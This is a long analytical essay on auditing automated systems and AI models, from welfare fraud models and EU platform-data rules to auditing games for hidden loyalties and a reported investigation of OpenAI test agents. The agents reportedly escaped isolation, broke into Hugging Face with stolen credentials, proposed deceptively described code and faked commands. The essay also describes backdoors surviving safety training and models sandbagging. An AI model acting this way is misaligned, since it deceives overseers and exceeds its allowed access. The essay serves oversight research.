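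The city had decided to equalize the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. At first that share was about 14% for Dutch applicants and 18% for others. Engineers removed most of this bias by changing how much weight past cases had in training. But in a live trial from June to August 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and women than men. It also increased the number of investigations without finding more applications that deserved one. The city dropped the model in November 2023.

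Establishing a gap between 14% and 18% takes about 1,300 applications per group. A three-month trial in one city may not have had that many, so chance could explain part of the reversal. Even so, an auditor who stopped after the first correction would have approved a model that later failed.

Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that the city had altered the totals, but admits it had to take them on trust. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. A hostile ministry could make up the numbers. Parliament could make that harder by requiring the ministry to deposit an encrypted copy of its records with a court before anyone designs the tests, and then letting a court-appointed expert rerun a few of the tests, chosen at random.

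### Recruiting volunteers

When an agency or company won't release data, an auditor can collect it from the people affected. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, mentions Mozilla's YouTube Regrets and The Markup's Citizen Browser, which collected from users what platforms had recommended to them. Europeans can also use data protection law to request their own records from a company and pass them on to an auditor, though the company then has some control over what the auditor receives. Studies of TikTok's files found that they contained links to videos but not the videos themselves, so the files become useless once the links expire.

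The group-comparison formula also applies to volunteers, but someone who contributes 100 posts doesn't count as 100 people, because those posts reflect one person's habits. Volunteers also aren't a random sample, since people who distrust a platform are probably more eager to help investigate it.

A company can obstruct outside auditors by cutting off their access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook said the extension broke its rules against automated data collection. The researchers also lost access to the company's archive of political ads. Neither side needed much compute, and more of it would not have helped the researchers, because Facebook controlled the accounts.

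Volunteers also have to know that a system affected them. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the outside auditors in Rotterdam found that citizens had no way to tell whether the model had flagged them.

### Systems that change, or treat testers differently

Audits go out of date. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the inputs stayed the same between the 2017–2018 version and the one the journalists tested. Platforms change their recommendation systems far more often. Stravato Emes reports that auditors checking TikTok's legal compliance couldn't verify whether the company had modified its systems during the period under review. An auditor can cheaply repeat a test every month, but only if she still has access, and last month's results may not hold for a version the owner deployed this morning. Keeping a dated copy of every version would solve this, but only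 the owner can do it.

A system may also treat testers differently from everyone else. The tools that platforms offer researchers leave out about half of what Instagram's Explore page shows its users and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed, according to the studies that Stravato Emes cites. Those gaps may not be deliberate, but a ministry could write software that scores test applications fairly and mistreats everyone else. Test applications can be recognized because they tend to come from new accounts with no history and in suspiciously similar pairs. Sending more of them would then only make the false result look more certain. The auditor would do better to study real applicants, or decisions that the ministry made before it knew about the audit.

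Some records never reach an auditor. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six government and police systems, including Amsterdam's welfare model, British facial recognition vans, Israel's Lavender, and a Chinese policing platform called IJOP. They pieced together each system's history from journalism, procurement notices, official statements and outside evaluations. They found that executive authorities, especially in the military and security services, often run centralized systems without formal oversight. They acknowledge gaps in their information because some of the systems are covert. They chose only systems with enough public documentation in English, which excluded any system that a government had hidden well.

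### A legal right to platform data

Researchers used to depend on whatever data platforms chose to offer. Twitter, now X, ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The European Union's Digital Services Act now applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These companies must give researchers access to data, undergo independent audits, and assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

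Article 40 of the act creates two kinds of data access for researchers (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). Paragraph 12 covers public data, such as posts, and the platform decides who qualifies. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, and a national regulator vets the researchers.

In 2025 the Commission added detailed rules on access to non-public data. According to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish law firm Matheson, a researcher applies to the regulator in her own country or in the one where the platform is based, and the regulator where the platform is based decides. If it approves her, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask for changes, go to mediation or appeal, and the regulator can withdraw access later. Most of the largest platforms are based in Ireland, where the regulator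 had not yet used its Article 40(4) power when Matheson wrote in 2026. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that the rules don't define "data" and argues that companies use the gap to offer only anonymized totals and ready-made datasets.

Enforcement has gone furthest against X. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access. X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research group, free access to its public data until the end of June, so it could study risks ahead of Hungary's elections. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. The Berlin court held that researchers have a right to the data and can sue for it themselves where they are based. Peers notes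 that EU case law hasn't yet settled whether private parties can enforce the act in general.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan. X promised free access, faster decisions, and terms of service that let eligible researchers collect public data automatically, the kind of collection Facebook had objected to in 2021. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the EU's board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, and that X has six months to carry it out before an outside audit. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, suspects that X may only want to avoid daily penalties. A tracker where researchers share their correspondence with platforms showed no case of X granting direct access. X is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government has said it will support X in the case, according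 to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Other platforms have faced less pressure over data. The commitments that the Commission made binding on Meta in November 2026 cover how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The Commission is still investigating whether Meta provides an adequate tool for monitoring elections in real time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

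Once researchers have the data, a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens can read a million posts of 100 tokens each for $10. But Stravato Emes estimates that enforcement proceedings take one to three years, longer than most election campaigns. Courts can be faster, as the Berlin case showed, if researchers sue within a month or two of a refusal.

The act also covers only online platforms and search engines. A researcher can't use it to get a ministry's list of removed voters or a city's fraud model, so she has to rely on open-records laws, which a government with a majority in parliament can weaken.

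In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, which brings an AI system under the same duties. Researchers might use those duties to find out what ChatGPT told people about an election. That could reveal a bias that already affects many users, but probably not a secret loyalty that hasn't yet affected its answers.

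## Auditing AI models for hidden loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty may produce no evidence of it until the person it serves needs the model to act on it, whereas a biased welfare model produces evidence every time it scores someone. An auditor who wants to catch the loyalty earlier has to find out what the model would do in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. She may not know what those circumstances are, what behavior to look for or whom the model serves.

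An auditor who samples conversations at random may miss a hidden loyalty, because the aggressor can make it show as rarely as he likes. If it shows in one ordinary conversation in ten million, she needs 30 million random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 1,000 tokens each and $10 per million tokens, that would cost $300,000, which a government could pay. But the model might be disloyal only when an officer asks whether to obey a court order during an emergency. If ordinary conversations never include that question, sampling more of them won't reveal the loyalty.

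Keeping violations rare also hurts the aggressor less than it hurts the ministry. A ministry that wrongly removes fewer voters steals fewer votes, but a secretly loyal model can behave perfectly for years and still do everything the aggressor wants on the one day he needs it to.

### Games with a planted secret

Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a secret into a model and others try to find it. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded it, whether or not its answers were good, and to conceal this objective, called reward hacking. Three of the four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly didn't reveal the objective, but that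 interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts, could.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can play it any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the Marks game by talking to the model, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts. Because it tended to fixate on its first idea, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

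Ten independent attempts at 13% each would succeed 75% of the time if somebody could always pick out the right answer, and four would be enough for 42%. So the agents probably made the same mistakes, or the pooling step sometimes missed the right answer. Even 42% may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers had used the same game to develop it.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigating agent wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. When it could only chat with the model, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. At $10 per million tokens, the agent's writing cost at most 25 cents per attempt, not counting the compute for the model being tested. A well-funded audit might succeed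 more often by using more test-time compute. However, a real auditor can't submit ten guesses and be told that one is correct.

The agent did best with tools that had a second model write many varied prompts. One of these tools asks the model under test to write the user's side of a conversation, which tends to reveal the kinds of users that appeared in its training. The agent used it on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, which is close to a loyalty to one group. These models wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies and found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, while it rarely found it without the tool.

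*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that deliberately underperform on tests, as a secretly loyal system might when working for its master's opponents. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly. They classified two correctly once they could retrain the models, which can bring out hidden abilities. Harmless quirks in some models also caused false alarms.

### What access bought and what effort bought

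The table separates the experiments in which auditors put in more effort from those in which they got more access.

| Experiment | What the auditors added | Type | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Many agents, with pooled findings | Effort | 13% to 42% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, all models | A second model that writes varied prompts | Effort | 35.5% to between 51.6% and 58.0% |
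| Sheshadri and colleagues, the models that were easiest to audit | Tools that read the model's internals | Access | 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, models with the stronger training against confessing | Tools that read the model's internals | Access | Down by 3.5 to 3.8 points |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Permission to retrain the models | Access | 1 of 5 to 2 of 5 |

Effort looks more worthwhile than access, but the comparison understates the value of access. Anthropic's agents already had the training data and the model's internals before anyone ran more agents, and the researchers found that both were key to winning. The gains in the second row also came mostly from models trained on documents about their secret. When models instead learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on plain chat by more than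 2.1 points. An aggressor who hides a loyalty carefully may therefore defeat both kinds of auditor, though nobody knows which of these models one with a real secret loyalty would resemble.

The debate over how much access auditors need predates these experiments. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it carries less risk than stronger access and gives concrete evidence about the particular system. These positions are compatible, but the later paper also holds that black-box results faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice. For a model with a secret loyalty, that is true only of the situations the auditor tested.

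Some forms of access also save compute. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that auditors can expose hidden behaviors by retraining a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. Auditors don't need to know what triggers a behavior, so they avoid a compute-intensive search for the right prompt. The method worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it properly with other ways of auditing. It also requires either open weights or permission to retrain the model.

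### Loyalty to one person

Lamerton and Roger ran the experiment closest to Forethought's scenario. They trained small models to favor a particular politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behave like ordinary assistants. They tested the models with black-box methods, giving the auditors different amounts of information. Auditors using standard prompting techniques found nothing until they knew which politician to ask about, and even then they rarely succeeded. Knowing the circumstances without the name didn't help.

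Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test a model for loyalty to every plausible person in every plausible circumstance and see where its behavior changes. They consider the full search too expensive. If she lists 1,000 people and 1,000 circumstances and holds 20 conversations for each pair, she needs 20 million conversations, which cost about $2 million at 10,000 tokens each. A government could afford this, but a newsroom couldn't. If a tip about who benefits gives her good reason to suspect one of ten people, such as the developer's chief executive or the head of state, the cost falls a hundredfold, to $20,000.

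An auditor's list of circumstances to test has to include the one in which the model acts on its hidden loyalty, and she has to know how innocent models behave there. In the experiment, models without any planted loyalty sometimes gave answers that looked loyal when auditors pushed them hard enough, so she needs to repeat the test with other politicians' names and with a model she trusts.

Lamerton and Roger worked with small models and ran few conversations per test, so they may have missed weak signals. But they think a better-equipped attacker could make the loyalty more reliable than they did. Theoretical computer scientists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some hidden behaviors can escape every feasible test, so even a checker with the aggressor's entire compute budget would fail to find them.

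### Protecting against a loyalty nobody can find

An auditor who can't find a loyalty may still be able to remove it or limit the harm it does. The obvious way to remove it is to retrain the model, but the "sleeper agent" experiments suggest that this is unreliable. Lamerton and Roger cite them as evidence that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model against its bad behavior can teach it to hide the behavior instead. An auditor who retrains a model and then sees nothing wrong can't tell whether the loyalty is gone or hidden.

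A buyer can also make a hidden loyalty less useful to an aggressor without removing it. An army could let a model schedule fuel deliveries but give it no way to issue orders or open communication channels. This takes almost no compute, but it gives up most of what a general would want the model for, and the person who sets the model's permissions may be the aggressor.

Checking how the developer trained the model looks more promising, because the auditor can look for the cause of the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger had an inexpensive model read samples of the training data, and it flagged some of the examples that had planted the loyalty. Its flags became less precise as they mixed in more ordinary data, but one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. Reading all the data may also be feasible, since reading ten trillion tokens once would cost $1 million at $0.10 per million tokens.

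However, the examples in this experiment openly encouraged extreme acts, so they were relatively easy to spot. Other researchers have shown that data can pass on a trait even when each item looks harmless, and Lamerton and Roger accept that such methods might defeat this check entirely. The auditor also needs proof that she has the real training data. Shavit's scheme of snapshots and spot checks could provide that proof, but only if the developer kept the records from the beginning.

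A third precaution is to buy from several suppliers. If a ministry of defense puts every important question to models from three independent companies, a hidden loyalty in one of them should show up as a disagreement. This triples the compute for each question, which is far less than parity would take. The ministry doesn't have to know which model is disloyal or what triggers it, and one honest supplier is enough to produce a disagreement, as in refereed delegation.

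Honest models also disagree with each other. If they differ on 5% of 10,000 questions a day, officials have 500 disagreements to sort through daily, and they could easily mistake a loyal model's advice for an honest disagreement. The suppliers may also be less independent than they seem, because companies often train models on text that other models wrote. A head of state who wants loyal systems can also pressure every supplier in the country at once.

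### Six days with a developer's logs

Auditors can also examine what a model has done. The best example so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the nonprofit METR. In July, OpenAI tested AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to share messages. About 700 then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Nobody was trying to seize power, but a small outside body had to work out what a much larger company's systems had done.

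Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their private reasoning. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

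Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was five million, the whole set was 6.5 billion tokens, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 180 working years to read. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the team process 400 million tokens a minute, enough for the model to read the whole set in about 16 minutes. So the investigators had plenty of compute for reading, even though their bill was tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

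The AI agents that read the transcripts wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check in the time available. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whoever they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The first AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

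The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence, but about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that same model. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie. Someone investigating a secret loyalty should use a different company's model or an open one, and would then probably have to pay for the compute themselves.

The quality of the evidence depended on OpenAI's cooperation. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search, and the team substantially revised its report. To see what was still missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the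 messages. This check works because the board was a separate record from the transcripts.

Several things remained out of reach:

- The team couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- It couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset.
- Around 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked. All the cases the team found were small tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.
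- OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with METR. How the behavior arose in training wasn't among them.

A secret loyalty would come from training, so the most important question in an audit for one is which training caused the behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace misbehavior to particular training runs, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

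OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI's redactions, apart from any the report points out, covered nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgment while negotiating the text. An auditor that depends on companies for future invitations has a reason to soften its criticism, however much compute it has.

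### Who may look inside in late 2026

Outside access to frontier developers in the United States has grown since that investigation, mostly through promises. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord doesn't set a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could perhaps satisfy the accord by hiring an auditor who only reads safety paperwork, and such an auditor would learn very little about a hidden loyalty.

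Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access like an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company is developing three levels of access. The table compares these levels with the August investigation.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Who decides what they publish |
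|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | One narrow topic, currently the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication |
| Anthropic, second level | More information than at the first level | The evaluator, although Anthropic can redact passages and the evaluator can publicly dispute this |
| Anthropic, third level (METR) | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture | As at the second level |
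| OpenAI, August investigation (METR) | Datasets that OpenAI supplied to answer seven questions | METR, after redactions by OpenAI |

The third level excludes customer data, which is a serious gap. If a model gives subtly bad advice to one party's campaign staff, the evidence is in those customers' conversations. The evaluators can test for this disposition, but they can't see whether it has already had an effect.

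OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The August investigation suggests he is at least partly right, since three people got through a thousand transcripts with AI readers but couldn't check most of what those readers reported. More people might have fixed that, though more AI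 readers would not have. A narrower question, such as whether anyone had changed the training data for the next model without review, would also have helped.

Anthropic also provides METR with hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. NDTV mentions no separate compute budget, and OpenAI's free credits in August were a favor for a single investigation. This arrangement is convenient if the company is honest, but much less reassuring if its leaders are attempting the power grab, because they choose the evaluators, supply their tools and can end their access. Embedded evaluators are more likely to catch an engineer or a single executive who plants a loyalty without their colleagues' knowledge, because the rest of the company then has good reason to help the evaluators.

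## Reporters, leaked records and courts

Unlike an embedded evaluator, a reporter can look at a company's records without its permission if somebody inside is willing to hand them over. A court can order a company or ministry to produce its records. Both checks are much older than AI, which has mainly reduced the work of reading the records once somebody has them.

### Searching a leak

In most investigations of this kind, reporters obtain records or find people who will talk, search the material, corroborate what they find, and publish it in a form they can defend in court.

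Compute helps little with the first step, obtaining the records. Software can draft records requests and collect public registers, but someone with access to secret files still has to decide to risk leaking them.

Compute helps most with searching. The Panama Papers, a leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca that newspapers began publishing in 2016, contained 11.5 million documents. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, reading all of them once takes

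11,500,000 × 1,000 = 11.5 billion tokens

At $0.10 per million tokens, that costs $1,150. With a better model at $2 per million, it costs $23,000. Even a small newsroom could afford the first amount, and the second will fall as inference prices do.

The bill would be somewhat higher. If the model writes a 100-token note on each document and output costs four times as much as input, the notes add 40%. Each pass also covers only the questions reporters thought to ask, so new questions require more passes, and twenty passes with the cheaper model cost as much as one with the better model. Reporters can avoid most repeat passes by having the first one extract names, dates and amounts into a database, which they can search for almost nothing.

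Reading what the model flags takes much longer. Suppose 1,000 of the documents matter to the story. If the cheap model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, reporters receive 900 useful documents and about 57,500 useless ones. At two minutes each, that's more than 1,900 hours of reading, or about a year's work for one person. A model that costs $10 per million tokens could reread the flagged documents, with 5,000 tokens of context each, for about $2,900. If it keeps 95% of the useful documents and discards 98% of the others, about 2,000 are left, which one reporter can read in under two weeks. Together, the two models miss about 145 of the 1,000 documents that matter. Reporters can accept that if many documents show the same abuse, but not if only one does.

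Corroborating the leak depends much less on compute. A model can match names in the leak against company registers, but reporters also have to check that the documents are genuine, interview witnesses, and give the accused a chance to respond. Publishing may then lead to a libel suit, whose cost depends on how much the accused is willing to spend.

### What newsrooms did with AI

In February 2025, Senator Ted Cruz published a list of more than 3,400 American science grants that he considered "woke". ProPublica had a language model read the description of each grant and suggest why somebody might have put it on the list. The reporters told the model to leave the answer blank if the text didn't support one, and checked its suggestions before using them. One grant, for a device to treat severe bleeding, seems to have made the list because its description contained the words "victims" and "trauma".

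In June 2025, ProPublica reported on an AI tool used to pick contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs for cancellation. An engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had written it. The tool showed a language model only the beginning of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica got the code and showed it to experts in AI and procurement. They didn't need the government's compute, because anyone could see the mistakes by reading the instructions and comparing the output with the contracts.

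Newsrooms have also published AI errors. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books didn't exist. A freelancer had written it with AI for an outside supplier, and nobody checked it. In February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica* retracted an article over quotations that an AI tool had invented. The reporter said he had been using AI to pull quotations from a blog post by the man who was misquoted.

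That second mistake is more worrying for investigations, because extracting passages from documents is what reporters most want AI to do with a leak. It's also easy to prevent, since any computer can confirm in a fraction of a second, without a language model, that a quotation appears word for word in a document. A summary is harder to check because somebody has to read the original.

An assistant that answers from the open web is riskier than one that works from a fixed archive. In October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters published their assessment of more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources.

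### A surveillance archive on Microsoft's servers

One of the best-documented recent investigations of a state's use of computing probably took very little compute. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the American National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The evidence, described in +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, consisted of interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and a cache of internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained.

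Unit 8200 could previously store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it classed as suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure. Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of other army units also buy cloud services from Microsoft.

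Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the archive often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when colleagues wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, they looked for an excuse in the archive. Several sources defended the project and said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Israeli military told the reporters that it complies with international law.

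If all 200 million hours were speech at 150 words a minute, the archive would contain 1.8 trillion words. Even if it were all transcribed, having a model read it at $0.10 per million tokens would cost about $240,000. Without reading any of it, the journalists could show that the archive existed, where it was and what the unit did with it, using a few documents and the people who had worked on it.

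The project's size also gave the reporters witnesses. Lawfare reports that, according to intelligence sources, the unit turned to Microsoft because its own infrastructure couldn't hold a whole population's calls. Engineers outside the military therefore knew about the project, and there were contracts and meeting notes there that somebody could leak. An aggressor with enough hardware of its own wouldn't create these outside witnesses and records, and one source told the reporters that buying servers would have been cheaper than using Microsoft's.

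In May 2025, after earlier reporting and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence to date that the military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 15, nine days after the new report, it announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations. On September 25, 50 days after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

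Microsoft's reviewers read the company's own accounts, documents and messages. They didn't open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to do so in this type of investigation. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft couldn't see. Microsoft says it didn't know about the surveillance. An intelligence source found that hard to believe of its Israeli subsidiary, telling +972 Magazine that executives there knew the unit had run out of space for audio files and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out."

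Microsoft's withdrawal of services may not have interrupted the surveillance for long. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that up to 8,000 terabytes left the Dutch data center soon after the article appeared, possibly for Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to requests for comment. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) publicized a letter from several rights groups asking Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributes to abuses. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, says the company still provides the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

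The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the summary doesn't mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel and that nobody examined the military's data. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* reports that the subsidiary's general manager and other senior staff left and that Microsoft France now manages it. It also emphasizes that Microsoft acted because of outside journalism, not criticism from its own staff. But some of the reporters' sources were Microsoft staff, so staff did matter once they could talk to someone outside. Microsoft has since added a channel for employees to report such concerns anonymously.

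### AI on the reporter's own machine

Reporters who use somebody else's computers face the same problem as Unit 8200. If they search a leak with a rented model, they send every document to the company that runs it. That company may be the subject of their investigation, or may answer to a government that is.

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (November 2026) that open weights are the only way for dissidents and journalists to use AI without exposing their work. He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI system to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers. A government can demand them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. She may also be unable to pay,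 because these services usually require a card from a bank they trust. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home.

One lawsuit supports his concern. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organizations suing it for copyright infringement. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could hand over the conversations because they were stored on its servers. The news organizations benefited in this case, but a government could also go to court for a newsroom's conversations.

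*How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Gladstein, 2026), an essay from July, describes activists building complex products for ten or a hundred dollars instead of thousands. But it presents running AI on their own devices, without renting from companies that could spy on them, as something for the future. Gladstein concedes that running a model locally is still in its early stages. Models small enough for a phone aren't powerful enough for the personal agents he thinks activists need, which carry out tasks on their own. This suggests that many of the agents activists were using still depended on rented models.

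Laptops are further along than phones. The Atlantic Council expects more than thirty kinds of laptop with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, able to run AI models with about 120 billion parameters, to go on sale in the fall of 2026. Raffel, in *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, cites Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, an open model that runs at a useful speed on a recent MacBook Pro. It scores about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from 2025, on one benchmark index, though Raffel warns that such indexes measure usefulness imperfectly.

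The best open models still don't fit on a laptop. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, about eleven times the memory of those laptops. A reporter who wants to use that model has to either rent a server, which brings back the privacy problem, or belong to an organization that can buy one.

Keeping records private also makes reading them slower. A laptop that reads 1,000 tokens a second would need 133 days to get through an archive the size of the Panama Papers, and ten laptops would need about two weeks. That is slow compared with METR's 400 million tokens a minute at OpenAI, but a newsroom that has spent months winning a source's trust can probably wait two weeks.

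There are a few objections to Gladstein's claim that open weights are the *only* safe way. Running a model locally doesn't help if the police seize the laptop or infect it with spyware, and an agent that books travel or messages people reveals its user's plans to whoever handles the bookings and messages. There are also intermediate options, such as services that run models inside hardware designed to stop the operator from reading what passes through it. Users then have to trust the chipmaker instead, which may be good enough for a European newspaper with a sensitive story but is a lot to ask of someone who could go to prison.

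Privacy also doesn't remove the worry about secret loyalties in open models from Chinese companies. These companies keep most of their training data and code to themselves, as Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026) points out. A critic of Beijing can test such a model on documents whose contents she already knows, but the experiments with planted loyalties showed that this may not find much.

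Open weights also help the people she is trying to resist. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing the guardrails from open models used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. Krikorian defends open models in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), arguing that a company can cut off only its own customers, and the people critics of open models worry about were never customers. This argument is persuasive for criminals and for governments that can already get models elsewhere. It's less persuasive for a government that rents the best closed model and can't easily replace it. Unit 8200's move suggests that replacing a provider can be easy, but it is evidence only about storage.

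### How courts shift the cost

A reporter has to find the evidence herself, but a court can make the state produce some of it. In many legal systems, a government that interferes with someone's rights has to show that it had a lawful basis and a good reason. If the campaigner shows that the ministry struck an eligible voter off the register, the ministry has to explain why. If it can't, it loses, however much it has spent on AI.

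Court disclosure forces a ministry to produce records that a reporter couldn't have found. A well-funded litigant could once respond by handing over far more paper than the other side could read. This tactic works much less well now that a cheap model can read a million documents for about $100. Withholding documents still works until a judge notices.

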